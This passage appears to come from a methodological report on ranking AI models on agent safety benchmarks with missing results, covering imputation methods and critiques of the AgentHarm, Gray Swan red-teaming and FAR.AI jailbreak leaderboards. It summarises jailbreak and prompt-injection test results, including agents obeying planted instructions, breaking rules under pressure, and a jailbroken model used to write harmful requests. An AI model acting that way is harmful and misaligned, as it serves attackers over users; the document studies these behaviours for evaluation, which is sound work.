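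Maverick has no AgentHarm result, but it would rank ahead of Grok if its harm score there were below 0.33. Ten of the eleven models with AgentHarm results scored 0.20 or less, so Maverick could quite plausibly be ahead of Grok, even though averaging only the available results puts it last.

Medical statisticians call this a tipping-point analysis. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* describes it as determining how strongly the missing data would have to depend on the outcome to explain away a finding. It is useful when researchers cannot easily name a plausible value for the missing data but can recognize an implausible one.

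In a simulated patient study, *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies* found that a treatment's benefit would stop being statistically significant if treated patients who didn't reply were about 4.7 points worse off than predicted, and would disappear at 7.2 points. Known differences between patients who replied and those who didn't were 4 to 6 points, so a hidden gap of 7.2 points was only just plausible.

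The same calculation helps an evaluator decide whether to pay for a missing run. Suppose each benchmark in the example has 100 independent pass-or-fail tasks. At the usual 95% level, A would be clearly ahead only if B scored below about 35 on the hard benchmark, and B would be only if it scored above about 73. Any score in between would leave the order unsettled, so an evaluator who expects B to score around 50 should plan for more than 100 tasks.

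### A stricter procedure for pairs

*What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) combines several of these checks into one procedure for public leaderboards. The evaluator first states a target, which is the mix of tasks the comparison is meant to represent. For a coding benchmark, that might be an equal share of tasks from each software project.

The common-support condition requires both agents to have results in every group of tasks that the target includes. If either agent has no results in a group, the procedure does not compare them unless the evaluator narrows the target and says so.

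Each agent's score is then the sum, over all groups, of the group's weight in the target times the agent's success rate in that group. The procedure calculates the gap between the two scores with a 95% interval and gives the pair the first of these labels that fits:

| Label | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Unsupported | The target includes a group in which one agent has no results |
| Verifier-sensitive | Expert graders and an automatic grader pick different winners |
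| Underpowered | The interval includes zero, or the gap is smaller than 2 points |
| Target-sensitive | The target clearly reverses the published order, or clearly moves the gap by more than 2 points |
| Stable | None of the above |

If the target is all three benchmarks in the example, every pair is unsupported, because each pair lacks at least one result. If each pair is compared only on the benchmarks both models have results for, the circular ranking no longer looks like a contradiction, because "A beats B" and "C beats A" are claims about different sets of benchmarks. With 100 tasks per benchmark, all three comparisons would still be underpowered. For example, A's 2-point lead over B has an interval from about −4.5 to +8.5.

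The procedure also measures how much the weights would have to change to reverse a result. C leads A when the easy and hard benchmarks have equal weight. If the hard benchmark's weight is w, A's lead is 5 × (1 − w) − 10 × w = 5 − 15w, which is zero when w is one third. Moving a sixth of the total weight from the hard benchmark to the easy one would therefore tie A with C. No weighting of the benchmarks that A and B share would put B ahead of A.

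Huang tested the labels on simulated data with known answers, and they were correct in 96% to 100% of runs. The 2-point margin is only a default. For an agent that handles bank transfers, one extra successful attack per hundred might matter a lot, so a safety ranking should set its own margin. The name "underpowered" can also mislead, because more tasks won't produce a winner if the true gap is below the margin.

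### What the procedure found

Huang applied the procedure to public results that measure agents' capabilities rather than their safety. SWE-bench Verified had 134 submissions on 500 tasks from 12 software projects. The ten highest-scoring submissions form 45 pairs. With equal weight on each project, 5 pairs were stable, 1 was target-sensitive and 39 were underpowered.

Even the five stable results need caution, because if all ten submissions were equally good, 45 separate 95% intervals would still be expected to show about two false differences. When Huang widened the intervals to account for all 45 comparisons, no pair had a clear winner. This agrees with the 13-model top tier that Xu and colleagues found on the same benchmark. A buyer who had picked two submissions in advance could fairly use the narrower interval for that pair.

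These pairs had results in every group, so filling in missing results would not have helped. Missing results did limit the comparison on AgentRewardBench, a collection of runs by four web agents in four groups of tasks. The agent running Llama 3.3 had no runs in one group, VisualWebArena. Huang limited the comparison to the other three groups, where four of the six pairs of agents were stable and two were underpowered.

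This removed VisualWebArena from every comparison, including those between agents that had completed it. GPT-4o had the highest success rate on that group of tasks. Its overall score was 1.1 points behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet's on the original mix of tasks and 2.4 points behind after the change. The gap may have widened partly because of the lost group and partly because of the new weights. Choosing the shared task groups separately for each pair of agents would have kept all four in the comparison between Claude and GPT-4o.

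The tradeoff was worse on τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark. Of its 44 public submissions, Huang kept four that had comparable results for airline, retail and telecom tasks. All six pairwise comparisons among them were underpowered, and none produced a clear winner. Including results from different test settings would have been risky, though, because the success rate of OpenAI's o4-mini on telecom tasks ranged from 42% to 99% depending on the setting.

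Less detailed data can make a ranking look firmer than it is. On Open Agent, a leaderboard that publishes only summary results, all 66 pairs among the top 12 agents were stable. But without results for individual tasks, Huang couldn't check how much the gaps depended on which tasks were in the test.

### What each rule costs

In the three-model example, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Order | Cost |
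|---|---|---|
| Average the filled cells | B, then A and C tied | Nothing dropped or withheld, but B leads because it lacks a hard test |
| Keep only shared benchmarks | A, B, C | Two of three benchmarks |
| Keep only complete models | A alone | Two of three models |
| Compare each pair on what it shares | A over B, B over C, C over A | One or two benchmarks per pair, and any overall order |
| Worst-case bounds | none | All three comparisons |
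| Huang's procedure, with all three benchmarks as the target | none | All three comparisons |

Averaging only the available results is the one rule here that a safety ranking should avoid. It rewards a developer for skipping a hard test, which none of the other rules does directly. Because this effect is hidden, the rule looks like the one with the smallest drawback.

For a public list, it is usually best to rank models on a core set of shared benchmarks that the evaluator chose in advance. Models without complete results can go in a separate list with their possible ranks. This approach works only if the core set includes hard tests. Ranking the three example models on the easy benchmark alone would be fair to all of them, but readers would learn little about which is safest in difficult situations.

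Someone choosing between two models can compare them on every test both have completed, without ranking all the models. They can then calculate break-even scores for the missing results, meaning the scores at which the two models would tie. This uses more of the evidence than an overall ranking and shows what could change the answer. If the break-even scores are all plausible, the choice has to rest on something else, such as a new test or a statistical prediction of the missing results.

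## Estimating the missing scores

An evaluator who can't run a missing test can still estimate its result from other results. Averaging only the available scores is a crude way to do this. More careful methods fill in rankings, fit a model of agent ability and test difficulty, or complete the table of scores from a few underlying patterns.

The invented table from the previous section shows how their estimates can differ. A scored 95 on the easy benchmark, 80 on the medium one and 50 on the hard one. B scored 93 on the easy benchmark and 78 on the medium one, but has no score on the hard one. C scored 90 on the easy benchmark and 60 on the hard one, but has no score on the medium one.

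### Filling in rankings

Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation*, use only the order of the models on each benchmark and ignore the size of the gaps. Their method has four steps:

1. Rank the tested models on each benchmark.
2. Consider every complete order that keeps the tested models in that sequence. A beat B on the middling benchmark, so the possible orders are C-A-B, A-C-B and A-B-C.
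3. For each pair of models, find the share of those orders in which one is ahead of the other. C is ahead of A in one order out of three and ahead of B in two out of three.
4. For each model, add up the shares in which other models are ahead of it, over all benchmarks. The model with the lowest total comes first. This way of adding up places is called a Borda count.

The example gives these totals:

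| Model | Easy | Middling | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 2.00 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0.33 | 3.33 |
| B | 1 | 1.67 | 1 | 3.67 |

The method doesn't require listing the possible orders, which could number in the quintillions for 20 models. If a benchmark has results for n models, an untested model is ahead of the one in kth place in k/(n + 1) of the possible orders. Two untested models are each ahead in half of them. Anyone programming the method should follow the paper's definition of these shares, because the paper's printed rule for two tested models has the 0 and the 1 swapped.

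An untested model always gets the middle place on average. That helps a model that would have come last and hurts one that would have come first, so a developer who expects a very poor safety result still gains by skipping the test. It also explains why C finishes ahead of B, although B beat C on the only benchmark they share.

Ignoring the size of score differences is useful when benchmarks have different scales, but it makes a lead of half a point count as much as a lead of 50. Himmi and colleagues also calculate an interval for the share of comparisons one model wins against another, using a bound that depends on the number of comparisons. In the bound's usual two-sided form, a model that beat its rival on every shared benchmark would need at least eight of them before the 95% interval excluded an even split, and few agent safety tables have that many.

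### Ability and difficulty

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where examiners want to compare students who sat different exams. It gives each student an ability and each question a difficulty. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), used the simplest version in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, with models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions:

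P(model i solves task j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

Here θᵢ is the model's ability and δⱼ is the task's difficulty. A model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task that matches its ability, 73% at a task one unit easier and 88% at a task two units easier. Software finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the existing results. The formula then gives a predicted score for any missing result.

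Suppose each benchmark in the example has 100 equally difficult tasks. The best fit puts C's ability 0.13 above A's and B's 0.03 below A's, so the order is C, A, B. C is ahead because it passed 150 of the 200 tasks it shares with A, while A passed 145. The predicted scores are 53 for B on the hard benchmark and 81 for C on the middling one. C's lead has a standard error of about 0.25, so it is weak evidence that C is better than A. Someone who published only the order would still name a different winner from the Borda count's.

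CAISI fitted the formula to 35 models and 16 benchmarks in five domains, weighting each domain equally. It reports ability on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds of solving any given task.

CAISI estimated one score in its table, DeepSeek's 32% on a hacking test with 285 tasks, from the model's results on a subset of those tasks. This is a fairly safe use of the method, because the model attempted part of the same test. If a model attempts half of a test and passes 60% of those tasks, and the other half is one unit harder, its predicted pass rate is 36% on the other half and 48% overall.

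CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) repeats the 32% and notes that it is an estimate, but gives no margin of error. Every measured score in the same table has one, even though a margin matters more for the estimate.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index uses a similar formula for whole benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind it, gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α:

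Score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

The slope sets how quickly scores rise with capability. If a model's capability is 10 points above a benchmark's difficulty, a slope of 0.1 gives a score of 73% and a slope of 0.2 gives 88%. The index combines 41 benchmarks, and Epoch AI works out their relative difficulty from models tested on more than one. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

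The uncertainty in Epoch AI's published index values varies a lot between models. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o has an index of 129, with an interval from 127 to 133, while Alibaba's Qwen3-Max has an index of 144, with an interval from 140 to 160. Some entries, such as Google's Gemma 4 31B, have no index value. GPT-5.5 has the same value at low and very high reasoning effort. Using one value for both settings would be a poor choice for a safety index if effort changes how the agent behaves.

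The missing results aren't random. In a discussion of its *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI said it prioritizes frontier models, so its coverage of smaller ones is patchier. The formula can account for this if capability explains both which results are missing and what those scores would have been, but not if a developer withheld a surprisingly poor result.

A single number is a reasonable summary of capability, because models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. But *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* calls a single scale for humans and AI systems questionable, since some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models. It fits four abilities instead. A single number works less well for safety, because no one level of "safety" would predict both Llama-3.1-8B's high AgentHarm score and its low InjecAgent score. Several safety abilities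 might predict both, but estimating each one requires more results per model.

### Completing the table from two patterns

BenchPress, the prediction method in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, doesn't assume that every benchmark measures the same ability. It fills in a table as follows:

1. Convert each percentage score s to ln(s / (100 − s)), which spreads out scores near 0 and 100.
2. Rescale each benchmark so that all of them have the same average and spread.
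3. Estimate each cell as the overall average, plus the model's usual difference from it, plus the benchmark's usual difference from it, plus u₁v₁ + u₂v₂. The two u values belong to the model and the two v values to the benchmark.
4. To find these values, hold the benchmarks' values fixed and solve for the models', then do the reverse, and repeat until they settle. A penalty on large values keeps the method from fitting noise.
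5. Undo the first two steps to get percentages again.

The last part of the third step allows for a model being better at some kinds of benchmark than its average suggests. The strongest pattern in the completed table follows general capability. The next strongest separates coding and long-document benchmarks from those for competition mathematics and web research. Adding a third pattern made predictions worse.

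To measure accuracy, the paper repeatedly hid a random half of each model's known scores, fitted the method to the rest and compared its predictions with the hidden scores. The median error was 4.6 points, against about 10 for guessing each benchmark's average. When two models' true scores on a benchmark were at least five points apart, the completed table ranked them correctly 92.1% of the time. With no minimum gap, the figure was 83.8%.

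Those are good results for published capability scores, and they hold up on other data. On tables built from two independent collections, the median error was 2.9 points, while guessing each benchmark's median gave errors of 4.1 and 7.0. But a 90% interval for a single score was about 27 points wide, enough to cover much of a typical leaderboard.

Some of the paper's other figures look better than they should. It reports a median error of 2.6 points for new models after revealing ten of their scores, but counts those ten as predictions with zero error. Grok 3 Beta had 21 scores, so nearly half of the predictions counted for it were known results. The 3.93-point error for five well-chosen benchmarks counts revealed scores in the same way, and those five were chosen using the same table.

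The practical case for predicting missing scores is still strong. A prediction costs almost nothing, while some missing runs cost thousands of dollars. It can also include an uncertainty interval, unlike the implicit guess about missing scores in a plain average. BenchPress can identify its more reliable predictions in advance, and the median error was 1.8 points for the fifth of predictions rated most reliable. Evaluators could use these ratings to decide which tests to run, starting with those whose results are hardest to predict.

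### What hidden-score tests can't detect

A hidden-score test uses only published results. Suppose 20 similar models take a safety test. Ten score 90 and ten score 60, but their developers publish only scores above 75. Every published score is 90, so a method trained on the published scores predicts 90 for every model. Its error is zero on the hidden-score test but 30 points on the withheld results.

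Repeating the test won't help, because each run hides and checks only scores in the 90s. The measured error applies to the missing scores only if they are missing at random in Rubin's sense.

A model's published results can overstate its capability, as CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. On a suite that CAISI had fixed in advance and that included private tests, it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. This doesn't prove that DeepSeek withheld poor results, since it couldn't have run the private tests. But estimates of the missing scores based on DeepSeek's own table would probably have been too high, and testing the method by hiding some of the table's scores and predicting them wouldn't have revealed the error.

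Uneven coverage causes a similar problem even when nobody withholds results. Most known scores in the BenchPress matrix are for popular models and benchmarks, so most hidden scores come from the well-covered part of the matrix, while most blanks are elsewhere. One experiment varied how many models had a known result on the target benchmark. The 80% interval was 23 points wide with 20 such models and 32 points wide with five.

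Evaluators can check a method's estimates by running a random sample of the missing tests. If the method's 90% intervals contained only half of the true scores, there would be about a 1% chance of at least nine of ten sampled results falling inside them. Ten such runs can therefore expose a badly overconfident method, provided every run produces a score.

### The twelve-model check

Scores on one benchmark can predict scores on another only if the two benchmarks are related. Li and colleagues checked this for agent safety by running twelve models on AgentHarm, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ODCV-Bench. ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent breaks rules to reach a performance target.

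They measured overall agreement with Kendall's W. To calculate it, rank the models on each benchmark and add up each model's ranks. If S is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average, then for m benchmarks and n models:

W = 12S / [m²(n³ − n)]

W is 1 when all rankings are identical and averages 1/m for m unrelated rankings, which is 0.25 for four benchmarks. Li and colleagues found W = 0.10 for the eleven models with complete results. The p-value was 0.94, meaning random rankings would agree at least this well 94% of the time.

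Refusing to help a fraudster, ignoring an instruction planted in an email and obeying rules under pressure are different behaviors, and an agent can do one without the others. The result therefore doesn't mean that the benchmarks are bad, but it suggests that a missing score on one is hard to predict from scores on the rest.

With only eleven models, the check could also easily miss a weak relationship. W would have to reach about 0.46 to be significant at the 5% level, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of 0.28 between benchmarks. InjecAgent adds almost no information about how the models rank, because ten of the eleven had an attack success rate of zero on its 50 cases. AgentHarm also had only 50 cases per model, so noise probably changed some of its ranking.

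A more serious doubt concerns the AgentDojo scores. Li and colleagues calculated attack success as one minus the test's "security" value. By this measure, nearly every attack succeeded against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Grok 4.20 was the safest of the eleven models but the least safe on each of the other three benchmarks. In CAISI's July assessment, by contrast, closed US models withstood tailored hijacking attacks for longer than open-weight models. CAISI used a different test and mostly different models, so its results don't prove that the AgentDojo scores are wrong.

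But if the "security" value already counted successful attacks, the subtraction reversed the whole AgentDojo column. Recalculating W from the published, rounded scores, with the standard correction for ties, gives 0.19. Reversing the AgentDojo column raises W to 0.56 (p-value about 0.01), which would be fairly good agreement. The reversal would also put Llama 4 Maverick ahead of Grok in the averages discussed earlier, whatever Maverick's missing AgentHarm score is.

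Models kept a similar order across AgentDojo's simulated workspaces, and Li and colleagues argue that this shows the scores reflect real vulnerability. But the order would be just as consistent if the column were reversed. Li and colleagues have released their experimental records, so reading a few transcripts should show whether it is. Until someone does that, W = 0.10 is weak evidence that agent safety benchmarks are unrelated.

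### Other evidence on predicting safety scores

Other results also suggest that a model's score on one safety test would be a poor predictor of its score on another. Wang and colleagues' correlation of −0.33 between InjecAgent and AgentHarm doesn't depend on AgentDojo. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests but never refused during ten tasks that involved building working exploits. Both tests concern cybersecurity, but the result on one would not have predicted the other well.

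BenchPress has little safety data to learn from. Its filtered matrix includes only one benchmark labeled safety, which is also the hardest to predict from any single other benchmark. Its closest match is a coding test, with a correlation of 0.62, while the median correlation between a benchmark and its closest match is 0.97. That median is somewhat inflated because each closest match is the best of many candidates, and some pairs of benchmarks have only five models in common. The matrix also has at least 15 results per model, far more than agent safety tables usually have.

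Predicted scores are likely to be wrong for the models that matter most, because they tend to be too close to the average and a safety ranking exists partly to find outliers. If Llama 4 Maverick's exceptionally bad InjecAgent result had been missing, a method that learned from the other eleven models would have predicted an attack success rate near zero.

Prediction looks much more promising within one benchmark. On AgentDojo, the rank correlations between four of the workspaces ranged from 0.76 to 0.92, and this holds even if the column is reversed. If a model completed three of them but ran out of budget on the fourth, its missing score could reasonably be estimated from the other three. Prediction may also work between closely related tests, such as AgentHarm and the jailbreak test by Wang and colleagues, which had a correlation of 0.72.

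### When to show an estimated safety score

An estimate is worth showing beside measured results if it meets four conditions:

- The evaluator knows why the result is missing, and the reason has nothing to do with how the model would have scored. A high price can qualify. A blocked run or an unexplained gap in a developer's report doesn't.
- The estimate comes from other parts of the same benchmark, or from a test of nearly the same behavior in the same scaffold.
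- The method clearly beats guessing the benchmark's average in hidden-score tests on that benchmark, including tests that hide all of one developer's models at once.
- A random sample of the missing runs has confirmed that the intervals are wide enough.

The interval should depend on how closely the benchmarks are related. For a model with an average result on the benchmark used for prediction, the half-width of the interval is approximately:

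t × SD × √(1 − r²) × √((n − 1)/(n − 2)) × √(1 + 1/n)

SD is the standard deviation of scores on the missing benchmark, r is the correlation between the two benchmarks and n is the number of models with results on both. The multiplier t is about 1.74 for a 90% interval with 19 models. If SD is 20 points, the intervals are:

| Correlation | Example | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | Typical best match in BenchPress | ±9 points |
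| 0.72 | AgentHarm and the jailbreak test | ±25 points |
| 0.62 | BenchPress's safety benchmark | ±29 points |
| −0.33 | InjecAgent and AgentHarm | ±35 points |
| none | Guessing the benchmark's average | ±36 points |

The correlation of 0.72 is itself uncertain. Its 95% interval goes down to 0.17, and at that value the estimate would be no better than guessing the average. The evaluator should therefore calculate the estimate's interval using both 0.72 and a plausible low correlation. The interval should be wider still for a model with an unusual result on the other benchmark.

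If the reason a score is missing might be related to the score itself, the interval should extend further towards the unsafe end. Suppose the estimate is 70 ± 25, and a random sample of missing runs suggests that withheld scores could be up to 15 points lower than predicted. The interval should then be 30 to 95 instead of 45 to 95. If nobody can defend a limit on the difference, the interval has to be 0 to 100, and the estimate adds nothing to the worst-case bounds.

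The ranks should also reflect the uncertainty in the estimated scores. The item response model predicted 53 for B on the hard benchmark, and B needs 54 to tie with A. An evaluator who enters 53 and sorts the averages will always put A ahead of B. But if the prediction's 90% interval is 27 points wide, as is typical for BenchPress, B would pass A about 43% of the time. The evaluator should instead draw many plausible values for each missing score, rank the models each time and report how often each one comes out ahead.

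## Publishing a ranking and checking someone else's

An evaluator who handles every gap sensibly can still mislead readers by publishing only the final order. Readers need enough detail to see where the gaps are and to redo the ranking under a different rule. They can use the same details to check someone else's ranking.

### What to state

A published ranking should give:

- the rule for including models, the date the evaluator fixed it, and the name of every model that met it, including those with no results
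- the reason for each blank
- the endpoint and test date for each result
- the scaffold and the version of the scorer
- who paid for the runs, and any other ties between the evaluator and the developers
- what access the evaluator had, such as an ordinary paid account or an early version with the filters off
- the rule for missing results, covering failed runs, blocked requests and blank cells

A short code is enough to show why each result is missing. Without one, readers can't tell apart gaps with very different causes. Opus 4.1 has no result on Online Mind2Web because of the cost, Llama 4 Maverick has none on AgentHarm because of rate limits, and nobody knows why Command-R has none. A reader could reasonably ignore the gap caused by cost, but not the unexplained one.

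Scorer versions are easy to forget. The front page of *HAL*, Princeton University's agent leaderboard, lists two scores for Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench Hard, 77.8% from the automatic grader and 95.5% after people corrected the grader's errors. Anyone who copies one of these scores needs to know how it was graded.

Some of these items take only a sentence to report. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduced an index of how well models refuse harmful requests, states that the company tests closed models through their developers' own endpoints and runs open-weight models locally, without separate safety filters. Readers then know that a filter may have affected the closed models' scores but not the open-weight models' scores.

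### What official guidance asks for

Two official documents cover part of this list. The Canadian AI Safety Institute wrote *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which Canada's industry department (ISED) published. *Best Practice*, from July 2026, is the first joint guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU.

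| Item | ISED | The network |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for inclusion | no | no |
| Reason for each blank | no | no |
| Endpoint | model version and settings | version, provider, settings, and whether safeguards were on |
| Test date | no | not explicitly |
| Scaffold | more detail for complex systems | left to other guidance |
| Scorer | method, formula or code, and any judge model's version | scoring settings and exact code version |
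| Who paid | relationship with the developer | no |
| Access | no | no |
| Rule for missing results | no | no |

Most of the omissions make sense because neither document is about maintaining a table of many models. The Canadian post is mainly about how to report an evaluation, while the network's guidance is mainly about how to choose, run and debug one. The network leaves agent tests, safeguard tests and the interpretation of results out of scope, though it says many of the practices apply to agents too. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that future guidance will pay particular attention to agents. For now, an evaluator could follow both documents closely and still publish a ranking without disclosing which models are missing.

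ISED calls for confidence intervals on almost all results. In its example, a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right has a 95% interval from 74% to 89%, so another model that gets 87 right may be no better. ISED also advises evaluators to withhold dangerous test items and details of successful attacks. This advice rarely conflicts with the list above, because knowing why a result is missing helps an attacker little.

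A shared file format for results, such as Every Eval Ever, makes it easier to combine scores from different evaluators. But a results file can include only tests that somebody ran, so the evaluator still has to publish the roster of models with it and explain why any results are missing.

### Three rankings compared

The three rankings below have different gaps. *AgentHarm Benchmark* is Princeton's page for AgentHarm results. Gray Swan's *Agent Red-Teaming Leaderboard* comes from a public contest in which people tried to make agents break their rules. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes a ranking by the nonprofit FAR.AI of how well models' safeguards resist attempts to bypass them.

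| Question | *AgentHarm Benchmark* | Gray Swan | Timm and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models ranked | 6 | 22, of which 7 are anonymous | 4 |
| Rule for inclusion | none given | none given | latest flagship from each of four "leading providers" |
| Test dates | none given | March 8 to April 6, 2025, with some later chats | weeks of June 29 and July 13, 2026 |
| Testing per model | one run | 14,724 to 120,639 chats | 1,500 attack variants |
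| Tests agents | yes | yes | no |

### The AgentHarm page

The AgentHarm page has no update date, and the newest of its six models is from December 2024. The HAL team says on its front page that it has paused adding new models so it can work on measuring agents' reliability. That page lists nine benchmarks, but not AgentHarm. The latest post on the project's news page, Princeton University's *Latest updates and insights from the HAL community on Twitter*, is dated December 3, 2025. The AgentHarm page is therefore best treated as an archive.

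The costs on the ranking's page add up to about $113 for all twelve runs, six on harmful tasks and six on harmless ones, with OpenAI's o1 accounting for $88 of that. The cost of running models is therefore probably not why the ranking is out of date. Staff time to maintain the test and check the results may well cost much more, but the page gives no reason for the missing models.

The page also omits the number of tasks the agents attempted. Every refusal rate matches a whole number of tasks out of 176, and none of the six rates on harmful tasks could come from the benchmark's full set of 440 tasks. The runs therefore seem to cover 176 task variants, probably four for each of 44 base tasks.

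The results are precise enough to separate two groups of models. Llama-3.1-405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and o1-mini have harm scores between 7% and 15%, while GPT-4o has 47% and GPT-4o mini 61%. Even if the 176 variants count as only 44 independent tasks, the gap between o1-mini and GPT-4o is more than three standard errors.

The order within the safer group is much less certain. Claude refused 155 harmful requests and Llama 141, a difference of one to two standard errors, depending on how closely the variants are related. For a firmer answer, readers can download the full logs and compare the two models task by task.

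The page includes no models from Google, xAI, Mistral or any Chinese developer, and none from 2025 or 2026. It therefore provides no evidence that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is safer than any of those models, or that a newer Claude model matches Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusal rate. Readers are most likely to go wrong by treating the page as a list of the safest agents on sale.

### The Gray Swan board

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran its contest with the UK AI Security Institute. In its results post, Gray Swan (2025) reports 1.8 million attempts, 62,000 successful attacks and 44 target behaviors, such as leaking secrets or misusing a tool. The leaderboard ranks models by successful attacks as a share of chats.

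OpenAI's o3 has 361 successes in 14,724 chats (2.45%), and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking has 1,636 in 112,513 (1.45%). The difference in sample size matters little. If chats were independent, the 95% intervals would be about 2.2% to 2.7% for o3 and 1.4% to 1.5% for Claude. Chats from the same person aren't independent, so the real intervals are wider, but o3 still has far more data than most agent safety tests collect.

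Timing is a more serious problem. Gray Swan added o3 and an anonymous model called Orion near the end of the contest. By then, participants had spent weeks learning which attacks worked on the other models, which probably made o3 look worse than it would have in the first week. A fairer comparison would use only chats from days when both models being compared were available. Outsiders can't make that comparison because the board shows only totals.

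Orion may also have faced different tests. Gray Swan released the target behaviors in four waves and paid a prize to the first person to break a given model on every behavior in a wave. For the first two waves, it lists a winner for every model except Orion. Orion has one of the higher attack rates, so if it had faced those behaviors, someone would probably have broken it on all of them.

The board's label for o3 is also doubtful. It lists the model as the version of April 16, 2025, but participants won all four o3 prizes between April 4 and 6. Gray Swan used a different label, ending in 04-03, in its May post, which already covered 13,958 of the 14,724 chats. About 95% of the chats therefore predate the post, and many of them must come from a pre-release version that may have differed from the public one.

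The number of chats a model receives also depends partly on how safe it is. Participants gained nothing in the main ranking by breaking the same behavior twice on the same model, so they had less reason to continue once they had succeeded. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 120,639 chats and Llama 3.1 405B had 57,904, although both appear to have been available from the start. A rule that admits only models with many chats could therefore exclude a model because it was easy to break.

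Seven of the 22 models are anonymous because their developers asked for it. Their attack rates run from 2.99% to 4.62%, and all eight of the safest positions belong to named models from Anthropic and OpenAI. If anonymity had nothing to do with rank, the chance that none of the seven would be in the top eight is about 2%:

(14 × 13 × 12 × 11 × 10 × 9 × 8) / (22 × 21 × 20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16) ≈ 0.02

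This is only weak evidence that developers preferred to name their better models. One developer may own several of the seven, and they may be unreleased prototypes that any company would keep secret. Gray Swan doesn't say whether the developers made their requests before or after seeing the results. Knowing this would help settle the question.

Keeping the anonymous rows was the right choice, because it leaves the named models in their true positions among the 22. But the board can't be used to rank companies. OpenAI's worst named model has an attack rate of 4.74%, and outsiders can't tell whether any of the anonymous models are also OpenAI's. No row names a Google model, although Google DeepMind helped sponsor the contest. The board doesn't show whether Google's models went untested or are among the seven anonymous ones.

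The ranking supports some broad comparisons. The three Claude Sonnet entries had attack rates of 1.45% to 1.85%, lower than the 5.88% and 6.48% for the named Llama models. The models in fourth to eighth place, from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, had rates between 2.42% and 2.58%, which are too close to rank given the differences in timing and participants.

The sponsoring developers also received the full set of attacks, which they can use to make their models safer. This gives them an advantage over other developers in any later test built from similar attacks.

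### The FAR.AI leaderboard

Of the three rankings, FAR.AI's has the clearest rule for inclusion. Timm and colleagues chose the latest flagship models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, which they call SpaceXAI. They explain that companies hosting closed models can add defenses around them, while attackers can manipulate an open-weight model directly. They don't explain what makes a provider "leading", so an outsider can't tell which company would be fifth.

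A universal jailbreak, in their terms, is an attack that gets a model to help with more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as biology or cybersecurity. They tried the same 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-designed ones on each model:

| Model | Universal among 1,000 random | Universal among 500 expert-designed | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
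|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

The data clearly support ranking Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol above Gemini and Grok on this test. None of the 1,000 random attacks on either of the top two succeeded, so the true success rate for each is probably below 0.3%, compared with 1.8% for Gemini. The data also support ranking Gemini above Grok, but they don't show whether Fable or GPT-5.6 Sol should rank first.

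The test conditions were not quite identical, although the launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes them that way. FAR.AI tested Gemini about two weeks before the other three models. It first screened Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol at medium reasoning effort and ran Gemini and Grok at high. The answer length limit was 8,192 tokens for Gemini, 30,000 for Grok, and 128,000 for Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol.

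These differences probably don't affect the main result. More reasoning usually makes a model harder to break, so the lower setting should have made Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol easier to break. The short limit may have cut off fewer than 0.1% of answers. The dates don't explain the gap either, because Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, which they tested in the same week as Gemini.

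*Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* describes FAR.AI's earlier work with OpenAI on testing GPT-5 and improving its safeguards. FAR.AI also sent frontier companies the full report before publication so that they could correct facts and fix weaknesses. Both ties to developers are normal for security research, and the tests are automated enough that the earlier work with OpenAI is unlikely to explain a gap of 18 to 0.

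The absent models are the main problem. FAR.AI argues that an attacker who fails with one model will try another, so overall security depends on the weakest capable model the attacker can access. That model may not be among the four. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, to write many of their harmful test requests. DeepSeek is not on the leaderboard, so the results don't establish that Grok 4.5 is the easiest frontier model to misuse.

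The leaderboard also doesn't rank agents. The models answered chat requests without tools or a scaffold, so the results don't show which of them would obey an instruction hidden in an email. The scores apply to the companies' products, including any filters, as they were when they were tested. FAR.AI promises to add new models as companies release them, so readers should check the test week of each row before comparing old entries with new ones.

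### Ranks, tiers and hidden blanks

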